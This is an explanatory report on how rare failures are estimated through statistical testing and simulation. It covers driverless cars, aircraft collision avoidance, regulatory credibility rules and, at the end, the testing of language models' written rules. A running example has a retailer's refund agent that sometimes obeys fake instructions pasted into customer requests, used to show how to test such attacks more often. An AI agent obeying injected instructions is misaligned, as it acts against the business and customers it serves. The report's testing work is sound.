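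Later specialists have not overturned the conclusion. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that can be claimed with scientific justification "relatively modest". The international standard IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

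### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Most trials in an ordinary test are uneventful. In importance sampling, testers deliberately choose dangerous cases more often than they occur in real use, and then correct for having done so. If case x has probability f(x) in use and g(x) in the test, each failure on it counts f(x)/g(x) instead of 1:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ), summed over the trials that failed

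Suppose one request in 1,000 contains a pasted instruction faked to look like the retailer's, and the agent obeys one in 100 of these. The error rate is then 1 in 100,000, so an ordinary test of 10,000 requests would probably find no errors. If testers instead put a fake instruction into half of the 10,000 requests, they should see about 50 errors. Each error gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and the estimate is 50 × 0.002/10,000, which is again 1 in 100,000. An ordinary test would need about five million requests to produce as many errors.

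The reduction in trials applies only to the danger that the testers thought of. The other 5,000 requests were ordinary, and even if the agent handled them all correctly, its error rate on ordinary requests could still be as high as 3 in 5,000, which is 60 times the rate the testers measured. If a dangerous case has no chance of appearing in the test, the formula cannot correct for its absence. The weights also have to be right. If fake instructions make up one request in 200, the true error rate is five times the estimate.

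Stratified sampling is a close relative. Testers divide the cases into classes, give each class a fixed number of trials, and combine the results according to each class's share of real use. The retailer might get these results from 30,000 trials:

| Class of request | Share of real requests | Trials | Errors | Errors per 100,000 real requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 94.9% | 20,000 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to 14 |
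| **Damage claim without a photograph** | 5% | 5,000 | 10 | 10 |
| **Pasted fake instruction** | 0.1% | 5,000 | 50 | 1 |

The estimated total is 11 errors per 100,000 requests, slightly above the retailer's limit of 10 per 100,000. Fake instructions caused most of the errors in the test but would cause few in use, so the retailer should work on damage claims first. Any further trials should probably test ordinary requests because their contribution to the total is the least certain, even though they have produced no errors.

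For driverless cars, Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, propose a limit on how often each class of scenario may lead to harm of a given severity. Testers divide this limit by an estimate of how often cars meet the scenario to get the tolerated failure rate. If a regulator tolerated one serious crash in 10 million hours from other cars cutting in, and a car met a cut-in every hour, it could fail in at most 1 in 10 million cut-ins. Showing this would take 30 million runs without a failure. For a scenario that arises once in 1,000 hours, the tolerated failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and 30,000 such runs are enough. The regulator would also have to consider the number of classes, since 100 classes that each just meet the limit could together produce 100 times the harm tolerated from one.

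### Accelerated driving tests, and an objection

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, applied this approach to simulated traffic. The surrounding cars mostly drove as people normally do, but the researchers trained them to recognise the few moments when a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in sharply, would be most revealing, and to choose which manoeuvre to make. Because these interventions were rare and the researchers corrected for them, the tests needed far fewer miles without biasing the estimated crash rate.

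The group extended the method in 2023. According to Mcity, a mobility research centre at the University of Michigan, the team removed the long uneventful stretches from the training data and kept the dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light. The team then drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks among simulated vehicles, and reported that testing went 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. A speed-up of that size would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000.

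These shorter tests would not provide the same evidence as 275 million miles on public roads. The method gives an unbiased estimate only of how often the car would crash in the simulated traffic. If the traffic model leaves out drivers who stop on a motorway to retrieve fallen luggage, neither the slow test nor the fast one will include them.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, dispute the value of much testing on dangerous scenarios. They argue that many methods create situations no car could handle, such as a vehicle cutting in when there is no room to brake, and then count the crash as the car's failure. They also reject the assumption that a car which passes a hard test will pass easier ones. Most of the eight openly available driving programs they tested sometimes passed a hard test but failed an easier one.

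The objection about impossible situations applies less to Feng and colleagues' method than to methods that only collect crashes. Their method gives almost no weight to a manoeuvre that real drivers almost never make, so a crash it causes barely affects the estimate. The inconsistency is a greater problem for any method that runs most of its trials on hard cases. If a car can handle a sharp cut-in and still fail at a gentle one, gentle cut-ins need their own trials, but accelerated testing saves time by running fewer trials of gentle cases.

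### Counting what is already known

The 3/n bound does not account for anything the testers knew before the first trial. For a given number of trials, it is the same whether engineers have checked a payment program line by line or have never seen it. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. When failures are rare, the conclusion depends heavily on the details of this prior, and an assessor can seldom justify them all.

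Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid inventing those details. The assessor states only a limited belief, for example that there is a 90% chance that the system meets its engineering goal. The method then finds the prior that fits this belief but gives the least favourable answer. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is no higher than b is at least

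θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Here ε is the engineering goal, which must be stricter than b, and θ is the initial confidence that the system meets that goal. In the worst case, a system that meets the goal has a failure rate of exactly ε, and one that misses it has a failure rate just above b, where a run without failures is least informative.

For driving, Zhao and colleagues set b to the human death rate and the goal to a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who was initially 90% confident that the cars meet the goal would need 69 million clean miles to become 95% confident that they match human drivers, compared with 275 million under the classical method. An assessor who was initially 10% confident would need 476 million. If the retailer set its agent a goal of one wrong refund in a million, the same formula would require about 7,500 clean trials at 90% initial confidence and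 52,000 at 10%, compared with 30,000 under the classical method.

The saving depends entirely on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on verification of the car's simpler safety systems and on the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. That is reasonable where such a record exists, but a developer has an interest in a high number, and Boeing's assumption about how pilots would react to MCAS shows that experienced engineers can be confidently wrong. The method also requires many more miles once failures occur. To show a death rate 20% below the human one after 43 deaths, it needs about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion for the RAND approach.

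In an August 2026 extension, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad found that vague records can make even a conservative calculation too optimistic. They considered a monitor that decides whether a driverless car should intervene, and that can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. If there have been no failures, it makes no difference whether the log distinguishes the two kinds, but after one failure it can matter a great deal.

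Suppose an assessor believes that a good monitor might almost never miss a danger and err only through false alarms. If the log records one missed danger, the worst-case calculation implies that the monitor is almost certainly not a good one, and no amount of clean operation restores the assessor's confidence. If the log records only "one failure", without the type, a finite number of clean trials is enough, so the assessor with less information ends up more confident. For clean trials to restore confidence without ignoring the type of failure, the assessor needs evidence that even good monitors make each kind of error at some minimum rate.

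### When the trials are worth less than they seem

All these calculations can fail if the trials are not independent. The retailer's testers might write 300 customer stories and have a language model produce 100 variations of each. That makes 30,000 trials, but if the agent's response depends only on the underlying story, they count as only 300, and the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the dependence is weaker, a standard approximation of the effective number of trials is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of variations per story and r is the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.1 reduces 30,000 trials to about 2,750.

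Successive decisions by a driverless car are also related, because the road rarely changes completely in a tenth of a second. Salako and Muhammad describe independence in that setting as "only approximate, at best". *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to related runs. Its model lets the chance of failure depend on whether the previous run failed, and the assessor states how likely such dependence is.

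The test must also have the same mix of cases as real use. If false claims make up 1% of requests, and the agent pays one in 100 of them and makes no other mistakes, its error rate is 1 in 10,000. After the forum post raises the share of false claims to 5%, the error rate is 1 in 2,000, although the agent has not changed. Running more trials with last year's mix would only measure the old rate more precisely.

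Finally, the bound of 3/n assumes that the checker, whether a person or a program, notices every failure. If it catches only a fraction d of wrong refunds, the bound becomes 3/(dn), so a checker that misses half of them doubles the number of trials needed to 60,000. No number of trials will reveal a kind of error that the checker cannot detect. This is a particular concern when the checker is a language model similar to the agent, because both may accept the same bad excuse. If the checker also wrongly flags one correct decision in 1,000, an employee has to spend time investigating about 30 false alarms in a run of 30,000.

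With driverless cars, it may be impossible to observe whether a monitor made the correct decision. If it makes the car brake and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been pointless. Salako and Muhammad explain that assessors then need another simulation to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. Salako and Muhammad's calculations do not allow for mistakes in these judgements.

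### Where more trials stop helping

Showing that failures are ten times rarer takes ten times as many trials. The table is based on assumed values of 5 cents for a computer to run and check a simulated request, one minute for a person to check it, and 2,000 working hours per person per year.

| Tolerated failure rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Cost if a computer checks | Time if one person checks |
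|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 1,000** | 3,000 | $150 | 50 hours |
| **1 in 10,000** | 30,000 | $1,500 | 3 months |
| **1 in 1 million** | 3 million | $150,000 | 25 years |
| **1 in 100 million** | 300 million | $15 million | 2,500 years |
| **1 in 1 billion** | 3 billion | $150 million | 25,000 years |

On these assumptions, human checking becomes impractical for showing failure rates somewhere below 1 in 10,000. Automatic checking could let a large company show rates of 1 in a million or lower, if it considers the extra trials worth their cost. Tests on real roads can establish injury rates before release, but not death rates.

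Gaps in the simulation often limit how low a failure rate the trials can support. Suppose the retailer's simulated customers never make a kind of request that accounts for 1 in 100,000 real requests. The agent might fail on every one of these, so the retailer has to add 1 in 100,000 to the bound from its trials. After 300,000 clean trials, the 3/n bound is also 1 in 100,000, so the total is 2 in 100,000. Even three billion more trials would not bring the total below 1 in 100,000.

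## How are driving and flight rules simulated, and when can the results be trusted?

The size of the gaps in a simulation depends on how engineers build it. To test a driving rule, they choose situations, decide how the other road users behave, score each run and combine the scores. A mistake at any of these steps can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### Choosing the situations

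Myers and Saigol worked on a library of scenarios for approving automated vehicles. The library describes each situation at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a plain sentence, such as "another car cuts in from the next lane". A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres and a speed difference of up to 5 metres per second. A concrete scenario fixes every value, and a simulator can only run concrete ones. If a logical scenario has five variables, testing every combination of ten values for each takes 100,000 runs.

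No car could pass many of those tests, and Li and colleagues want to exclude them. They show how to calculate the limit for a car that has to give way. Suppose the car is 10 metres from a merge, travels at 5 metres per second, can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and can brake at 4. It needs about 1.5 seconds to reach the merge. If traffic on the main road drives at 14 metres per second, the next car there must be at least 21 metres away for the tested car to go first. The tested car would arrive at about 8 metres per second and need another 8 metres to stop, so the road beyond the merge must be clear for at least that distance. If either condition fails, the car should wait, which it can do because it can stop from its current speed in about 3 metres.

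The most informative tests lie close to these limits. If testers instead started the car 2 metres from the merge, with another car 4 metres away, it could neither stop nor get through in time, and they would learn nothing about the software from the crash. A test can also be too easy. In an example from Li and colleagues, the traffic light is green when the car arrives, so the car would drive through whether or not it obeys lights.

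### Recorded traffic or traffic that reacts

In an open-loop test, the surroundings do not respond to what the tested car does. Testers might replay traffic that a car with sensors recorded on a real road. In a closed-loop test, the surroundings respond, so a simulated driver brakes if the tested car pulls out in front. These definitions come from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets out how fully automated vehicles can gain approval in the EU.

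Replayed traffic shows how real people drove. It works well for questions about perception, such as whether the software detects a cyclist. It becomes unreliable once the tested car moves differently from the car that made the recording. Suppose the recording car drove at 20 metres per second, with another car following 25 metres behind at the same speed. The software under test detects a pedestrian near the kerb and slows to 15 metres per second. The gap then shrinks by 5 metres every second, and because the replayed car doesn't brake as a real driver would, it hits the tested car from behind within five seconds.

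A replay can also hide a danger. A driver in the recording may have given way because the recording car was accelerating firmly. If so, the replayed driver will still give way even if the software being tested hesitates in the middle of the junction.

Closed-loop testing avoids both errors, but only if the simulated drivers react as people do, and those designed to provoke failures often don't. Li and colleagues collected results from several studies of who was at fault in simulated crashes. AV-Fuzzer, a tool whose simulated drivers react to the tested car, produced 192 crashes, of which 151 were the other vehicles' fault according to a manual analysis. In another study, which trained the simulated drivers by trial and error, between 6% and 37% of the crashes were not the tested car's fault. Tests in which the other vehicles follow fixed paths can be just as unfair to the tested car. In one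 such study, the other vehicles were at fault in all 1,109 crashes.

Li and colleagues propose having other vehicles follow fixed paths only where the tested car must give way. Those vehicles then have no duty to react, so it is realistic that they don't. This solves the problem for merges and crossings, but it cannot show how a car performs in a busy car park, where drivers have to respond to one another.

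Engineers also have to decide how much of the real car to include in a test. In software-in-the-loop testing, the driving program runs on an ordinary computer. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, it runs on the car's own electronics, which receive artificial sensor signals. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives on a track or a test bed among simulated traffic. Each step removes some assumptions but reduces the number of runs a team can carry out. *SimFusion* (2026) is one attempt to test driving software with simulators of different fidelity. A team could search for problems in a less detailed simulator, then repeat the worst cases in a more detailed one.

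### When one run decides, and when it cannot

Myers and Saigol suggest five criteria for good driving, which they would test in two ways. A car should never cause a collision, and it should allow for unreasonable behaviour by others, obey traffic rules, leave reasonable safety margins, and be considerate.

A prescriptive rule must always hold. If everyone else drives reasonably and the tested car causes a collision, the car fails, however well it does in other runs. A risk-based rule limits how often an outcome may occur. If another driver swerves into the car's lane, even a good car may crash or come too close. The run therefore receives a severity level, perhaps one of the four in ISO 26262. Whether the car is acceptable can be judged only from the results of many runs together.

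Suppose other vehicles cut in front of an automated car once an hour. A regulator tolerates a gap that stays short for too long after a cut-in once in 100 hours, and a collision with injuries once in a million hours. Testers simulate 20,000 cut-ins in the proportions in which they occur on the road. The gap stays short for too long in 140 runs, or 0.7%, which is within the tolerated 1%. None of the runs ends in a collision, but 20,000 runs without one can only show that the collision rate is probably below about 1 in 6,700, so the testers still don't know whether the car meets the injury limit of 1 in a million.

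Some rules belong in both groups. Drivers may cross a solid line to avoid a crash that somebody else is causing, and few people would want an automated car to do otherwise. Myers and Saigol would therefore treat traffic law as prescriptive when others behave reasonably and as risk-based when they don't. The result then depends on how "reasonable" is defined, and somebody has to write that definition precisely enough for a computer to use.

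A regulator could avoid writing such definitions by comparing every car with a reference driver, a program that represents a competent human. Myers and Saigol rejected this for the highest levels of automation because the regulator would have to build and verify its own driving program. Companies might also have to copy the program's decisions to be sure of doing at least as well in every scenario.

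In their trial version, the open driving simulator CARLA writes speeds and positions to a file, and a separate short program then scores the file. If the regulator later changes the definition of a safe gap, testers can rescore the old runs without repeating them, as long as the file contains the necessary measurements.

### How far behind should a car stay?

Mobileye, a company that belonged to Intel, proposed a mathematical definition of reasonable driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). According to Myers and Saigol, it is possible to prove that no collision results if all road users follow its principles. Its best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

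minimum distance = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

Here v is the speed of the following car and w is the speed of the car in front. The following car takes time ρ to respond and might accelerate at up to a during that time. It will then brake at b or harder, while the car in front brakes at c at most. The formula assumes the worst case for both cars.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is one second, and a, b and c are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. During the response time, the following car travels 20 metres, plus 1 metre because it accelerates, and reaches 22 metres per second. It then needs another 60.5 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 25 metres, so the minimum distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. The simpler stopping-distance formula at the beginning of this report gives 45 metres because it assumes the following car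 does not speed up before it brakes.

The result depends mostly on the choice of braking rates. The last column below applies if all cars are 4.5 metres long and keep exactly the minimum distance.

| Response time | Own braking (b) | Front car's braking (c) | Minimum distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | 1,180 |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 48.2 m | 1,370 |
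| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 36.3 m | 1,760 |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m | 2,720 |

A company that promises its cars will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² can shorten the gap by 20 metres. The cars must be able to brake that hard on every surface where the rule applies, including a wet road with worn tyres, but the formula gives an exact gap whether or not they can.

The formula also leaves out how other drivers respond to the gap. At 20 metres per second, 56.5 metres takes nearly three seconds to cover, which looks like enough room for drivers in the next lane to move in. If a car moves into the middle of the gap, it leaves about 26 metres on each side, so the automated car is now 30 metres too close. The automated car can restore the distance in about 15 seconds by driving 2 metres per second slower, but the cars behind it have to slow down too. If somebody cuts in once a minute,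 the automated car will spend a quarter of its time below the minimum distance even though it is driving correctly. A scoring program that treats the distance as a prescriptive rule must therefore allow time to restore it.

Simulation can help engineers choose the numbers in a rule, such as the gap a car leaves to the vehicle ahead. They could run the same stretch of motorway with gaps of 25, 35, 45 and 55 metres, and count the cut-ins, the hard braking and the delay for each. They would need closed-loop traffic, in which simulated drivers react to the car, because drivers in a recording reacted to the gap the recording car left. The results would depend on how readily the simulated drivers cut in, so the engineers should repeat the comparison with more and less aggressive drivers. If 35 metres comes out best every time, they have a fairly good reason to choose it, but if the ranking changes,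 they need to measure how real drivers behave.

### ACAS X: rules that a computer worked out

Large passenger aircraft carry a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the current system, TCAS, which follows a large set of if-then rules. TCAS extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and assumes the pilot will respond after five seconds. It works out whether climbing or descending would separate the aircraft more, then selects the mildest instruction that separates them enough. Changing one rule can affect the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis.

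For its successor, ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead had engineers assign a large penalty to a near-collision and a small one to disturbing the pilot. A computer then calculated which instruction, if any, had the lowest expected penalty in each situation. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a near-collision and 10 for an instruction. If an instruction would cut the chance of a near-collision from 0.5% to 0.1%, the expected penalty is 5 points for staying silent and 11 for issuing the instruction, so the system should stay silent. If it would cut the chance from 3% to 0.2%, the expected penalties are 30 and 12, so the system should issue the instruction.

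The actual calculation also takes later instructions into account. It produces a table of scores with more than 29 million regions, covering five quantities that describe the encounter. A reviewer can question the penalties, but the table is too large for anyone to check line by line whether it does what the penalties were meant to achieve.

Mid-air collisions are far too rare to compare two versions of the software quickly from service experience. According to Katz and colleagues, jet transport aircraft now collide in mid-air about once in 650 million flight hours and fly about 75 million hours a year, which works out to one collision in nearly nine years.

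Developers therefore test both systems on large sets of simulated encounters. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes a set generated by a statistical model of American airspace, built from nine months of radar data. The model treats the two aircraft's movements as related, because air traffic controllers often redirect both. The paper also describes a sample that spreads the distances at which aircraft pass each other evenly, from zero to 10,000 feet horizontally and zero to 2,000 feet vertically. This sample contains many more close passes than real traffic does, so, as with importance sampling, engineers would have to reweight the results to estimate how often failures occur in real airspace.

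Another method is to search directly for likely failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) did this for prototypes of ACAS X using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. RTCA, the body that publishes DO-178C, accepted ACAS X as a standard in September 2018.

### What the proofs added

All these simulations try a finite number of encounters. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, wanted a result for every position and speed. They counted it as a near-collision if two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The table was too large to verify directly, so they worked in three steps:

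1. For each instruction, derive the "safe region", the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who obeys will avoid a near-collision.
2. Prove with a proof assistant that this region really is safe.
3. Compare the region with the situations in which ACAS X issues that instruction.

A simplified example shows what such a region looks like. Two aircraft fly level towards each other at the same height, closing at 800 knots. One pilot receives an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, responds after five seconds and accelerates upwards at a quarter of the Earth's gravity. The aircraft reaches the required rate of climb about three seconds later and has gained 100 feet by 10.6 seconds after the instruction. The instruction is therefore safe if the aircraft are more than about 2.4 nautical miles apart when the pilot receives it. If the system issues it at 2 nautical miles, the pilot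 can do everything correctly and still have a near-collision.

Jeannin and colleagues found situations in which the version of ACAS X they examined gave instructions that conflicted with their theorem, so obeying them did not guarantee safety even in the simplified model. Some of the conflicts may have been harmless, because the first safe regions they derived assumed that the pilot would follow each instruction indefinitely, whereas ACAS X can correct itself a few seconds later. They then derived wider regions that allow for such corrections, and report that this led them to discover "very relevant unexpected behaviors of the system".

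A sample of encounters can easily miss situations like these if few aircraft in the radar data came near them. The proof cannot show how often such situations will arise. Some conflicts may also be deliberate compromises, since a system that warned of every conceivable danger would alert so often that pilots might stop trusting it. Developers can use the proof to find the conflicts and simulation to estimate which of them matter.

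The guarantee also depends on assumptions about people. In the full model, the pilot responds within a set delay and climbs or descends at least as hard as the specification requires, while the other aircraft keeps its speed and direction. If the pilot in the example took eight seconds instead of five, the safe distance would rise from 2.4 to 3.1 nautical miles. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions about the flight paths weaken the overall guarantee. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxed the assumption about the other aircraft. It treats the encounter as a game between two pilots, who may get in each other's way even though both want to avoid a collision.

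Proofs of this kind don't cover a pilot who does something else entirely. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions.

### The EU's test of credibility

Credibility is justified trust in a simulation's results for one stated purpose. The EU regulation on automated vehicles names five properties that contribute to it. The examples in the table concern a simulated emergency stop on a wet road.

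| Property | What an assessor wants to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | What can the simulation do, and what risks come with it? | It models tyre grip but leaves out spray on the camera |
| **Accuracy** | How closely does it reproduce measured data? | Simulated stopping distances are within 1 metre of those on a track |
| **Correctness** | Are its data and algorithms sound? | Calculating in smaller time steps does not change the stopping distance |
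| **Usability** | What training and experience do its users need? | Testers know that the tyre model does not work for ice |
| **Fitness for purpose** | Does it suit the conditions in which the car will drive? | It includes the road surfaces of the city where the service will operate |

The regulation requires a criticality assessment to determine how much scrutiny a simulation tool needs. It considers the consequences for human safety, which can be rated using the severity classes of ISO 26262, and how much the simulated results influence the driving system. Some tools then need a full credibility assessment, some need none, and the assessor decides for those in between. A program that draws roadside buildings for a demonstration video can probably skip the credibility assessment, but a brake model that replaces hundreds of track tests needs one.

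For a full assessment, the manufacturer must document its assumptions, the origin of its data and the competence of its staff. It must identify which inputs affect the results most, estimate the uncertainty in those inputs, and calculate how that uncertainty affects the results. It must then add a safety margin where necessary.

Suppose a simulated car brakes from 20 metres per second at 4 metres per second squared. It stops after 50 metres, 1 metre short of an obstacle. If the real brakes could be 5% weaker than the simulated ones, the real car could need up to 52.6 metres to stop and might hit the obstacle. The manufacturer should therefore count the run as a pass only if the simulated car stops at least 2.6 metres short.

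Some of this uncertainty comes from real variation, such as differences in grip between roads, which more research will not remove. The rest comes from ignorance, which better measurements can reduce. Under the regulation, manufacturers should try to separate the two. The regulation also recommends comparing different modelling approaches where possible, because if the predictions of two tyre models differ by 3 metres, at least one of them is wrong by 1.5 metres or more.

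The regulation lets the manufacturer choose how far the simulation may differ from reality and requires it to justify that limit for the purpose of the test. A single fixed limit would make little sense for a law that covers tyre models, camera models and simulated pedestrians. But a manufacturer can choose its limit after seeing how well its simulator performs, and the authority may lack the expertise to object.

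A manufacturer can compare its simulator with reality in only a limited number of scenarios. The regulation requires the manufacturer to choose these scenarios well enough that the simulator will perform the same way in others. If the simulator closely matches reality on dry and wet roads, that is some evidence that it will on damp roads, but hardly any that it will on roads covered in leaves. The manufacturer cannot calculate exactly where the simulator stops being reliable.

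Perhaps for this reason, approval cannot rest on computer simulation alone. The authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, including cut-ins at different distances and a lead vehicle that brakes at 6 metres per second squared or more. It may also run physical tests to check the simulator. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a proposed UN regulation that likewise combines virtual, track and road tests with a safety case.

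The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left the principles for simulation unchanged. It added requirements for cars that park themselves, as a step towards lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations per type per year. Without that limit, a small error in a simulator could affect many more cars.

### How medical regulators judge a model

In 2018, the American engineering society ASME published a similar method, V&V 40, for computer models of medical devices, such as a simulation of the forces on an artificial hip. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draws on the method in its guidance for manufacturers.

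V&V 40 starts with the question the model is supposed to help answer and the exact role it will play. It then rates the risk of relying on the model by two factors. Decision consequence is the harm a wrong decision could cause. Model influence is how much the model contributes to that decision compared with other evidence. The higher the risk, the more closely the model has to match reality and the more thoroughly the manufacturer has to show that it does.

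The same model can therefore need different amounts of checking. Suppose a carmaker uses a brake simulator to choose 50 emergency stops for a track test. A simulator error would waste some track time and might leave out a difficult case, but the test would still show how the car brakes in those 50 stops. If the carmaker replaces the track test with the simulator, the same error could put a car with weak brakes on the road. A wrong decision about the brakes would be equally serious in both cases, but the simulator has much more influence on that decision in the second.

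In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance that applies the same two factors to AI models used as evidence about drugs. One of its examples is a model that predicts which trial participants are at low risk of a life-threatening reaction and so do not need to stay in hospital after taking the drug. The model alone would determine who goes home, and a mistake could kill someone, so both factors are high.

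The European criteria are similar to these, but they measure how much the simulated results influence the driving system, while V&V 40 measures how much the model influences a decision. The V&V 40 wording is more useful because the rating takes the other evidence into account, but companies can abuse this. A company can list many track tests to make its simulator look less influential, even if all the tests were on dry roads and the simulator provides the only evidence about wet ones. An assessor should therefore rate the influence separately for each claim.

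### Comparing the simulation with the road

A manufacturer can measure the gap between simulation and reality by running the same scenarios in both. A single figure for agreement is a poor summary of the result. In the following invented example, a car goes through 200 scenarios in a simulator and again on a track:

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in the simulator** | 171 | 9 |
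| **Fails in the simulator** | 8 | 12 |

The simulator and the track agreed in 183 of 200 scenarios (91.5%), but the simulator missed nine of the 21 failures that occurred on the track. If the manufacturer uses the simulator to find failures, it will overlook about 43% of those that a track test would reveal. The eight false alarms matter less, because engineers can discover them by repeating each simulated failure on the track. Finding the missed failures would require repeating all the simulated passes as well, and avoiding those tests is the reason for having a simulator.

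The figures also apply only to one version of the car in one group of scenarios. If the scenarios were mostly easy, almost any simulator's results would closely match the track's. Of the 200 track results above, 179 were passes, so a simulator that never reported a failure would still have matched 89.5% of them.

After release, a manufacturer can compare its forecasts with what happens on the road. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to report every year on how their vehicles perform in use, and to show that the results are consistent with the earlier assessment. Suppose simulation predicted five minor collisions in 10 million kilometres. If the cars have 12 over that distance, the forecast was almost certainly too optimistic, because a true average of five would produce 12 or more only about one time in 200. Seven collisions could easily be due to chance. A small fleet will usually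 have too few deaths to test a forecast of them.

Even a long safety record may not show whether a forecast was right. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS reduced the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about eight when one of the two aircraft carried it. Between 1970 and 2025, the collision rate for jet transport aircraft fell by a factor of nearly 100. That fits the forecast, but radar, air traffic control and pilot training also improved over the same period, and we can't observe what the rate would have been without TCAS.

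TCAS shows how a forecast can go out of date. Its designers assumed levels of traffic density and aircraft performance that suited the 1990s. As the skies around airports became busier, TCAS produced many unnecessary alerts, particularly where pilots were already keeping apart by sight. A comparison from the first years of service would have revealed little of this.

### Can today's driving software be tested properly?

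Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect simulator would not be enough for testing current driving programs. Testers can try only a tiny share of all situations, so they have to generalise from those. Li and colleagues say this requires a program to be "rational" and "determinate". A rational program never fails an easier version of a test it has passed. A determinate program that has handled a manoeuvre from the start would also handle it from any point along the way.

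Their tests of eight open programs covered merges, lane changes and crossings, and five of the programs were not rational. In the four programs that rely on AI from camera to steering wheel, 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests in some situations ended in a crash or other safety failure even though the program had passed a harder version of the test. The researchers also report that rotating the whole scene on the map, without changing any distance or speed, could turn a pass into a failure.

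None of the eight programs was determinate when accelerating, and only one was when braking. Apollo, one of the best-known programs, slowed safely from 30 metres per second. When the test began at 27.5 metres per second instead, the car needed 26 metres more to stop than it had needed after slowing to that speed in the first test. The program that comes with CARLA crossed a junction successfully from one starting point. When the researchers restarted the test from a position and speed that it had passed through on that run, it accelerated less and hit another car.

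Li and colleagues conclude that designers cannot provide the guarantees society needs, roughly one failure in 100 million hours, unless they build programs with both properties in mind.

The most important reply is that statistical testing needs neither property. If testers draw scenarios at random from realistic traffic, their estimate of the failure rate is valid even when the failures follow no pattern. But this testing can't provide the guarantee, because demonstrating a rate of one failure in 100 million hours would take an impractical number of trials.

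Part of the inconsistency may also come from how the tests began. A car that is already braking has pressure in its brakes and a plan in its memory, but a car that starts a test at 27.5 metres per second may have neither. Speed and position would then not fully describe the situation. The programs might be more consistent than they appear, but testers would also have to vary the car's internal state, which would take more tests.

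Software from commercial driverless services was not among the eight tested, so the percentages may not apply to it. This does not show that commercial software has the two properties, but a company that believes its own does could run the same tests and publish the results.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose calculating each small step from the current situation alone, with a fixed function. The score table in ACAS X works in much this way, which made it possible to compare the table with a proof, region by region. But ACAS X describes an encounter with five numbers, while a car has to interpret a street full of people from camera images. Li and colleagues find it hard to imagine how designers could guarantee rationality in a program that learns to drive directly from such images.

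## How are written rules for language models tested before release?

Li and colleagues could use distances and speeds to define an easier merge. Requests to a language model have no such measurements, so testers cannot rank them by difficulty in the same way. Testers must also judge the model's answers against a document in ordinary prose rather than a formula.

Researchers can look for contradictions in a model's written rules by giving models requests that set the rules against each other. They can check whether a model follows the rules by turning them into a list of testable statements and trying to make the model break them. Neither test shows how often a model will misbehave with ordinary users. A company can estimate that before release by having the new model write new replies to past conversations.

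### Do the rules contradict one another?

Zhang and colleagues began with 3,307 values that earlier researchers had identified in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's language model. They drew 150,000 random pairs and used language models to write requests that force a choice between the two values in each pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Neutral requests often made the choice too easy, so the researchers added versions in which the user already leans to one side. Their analysis covers more than 300,000 requests.

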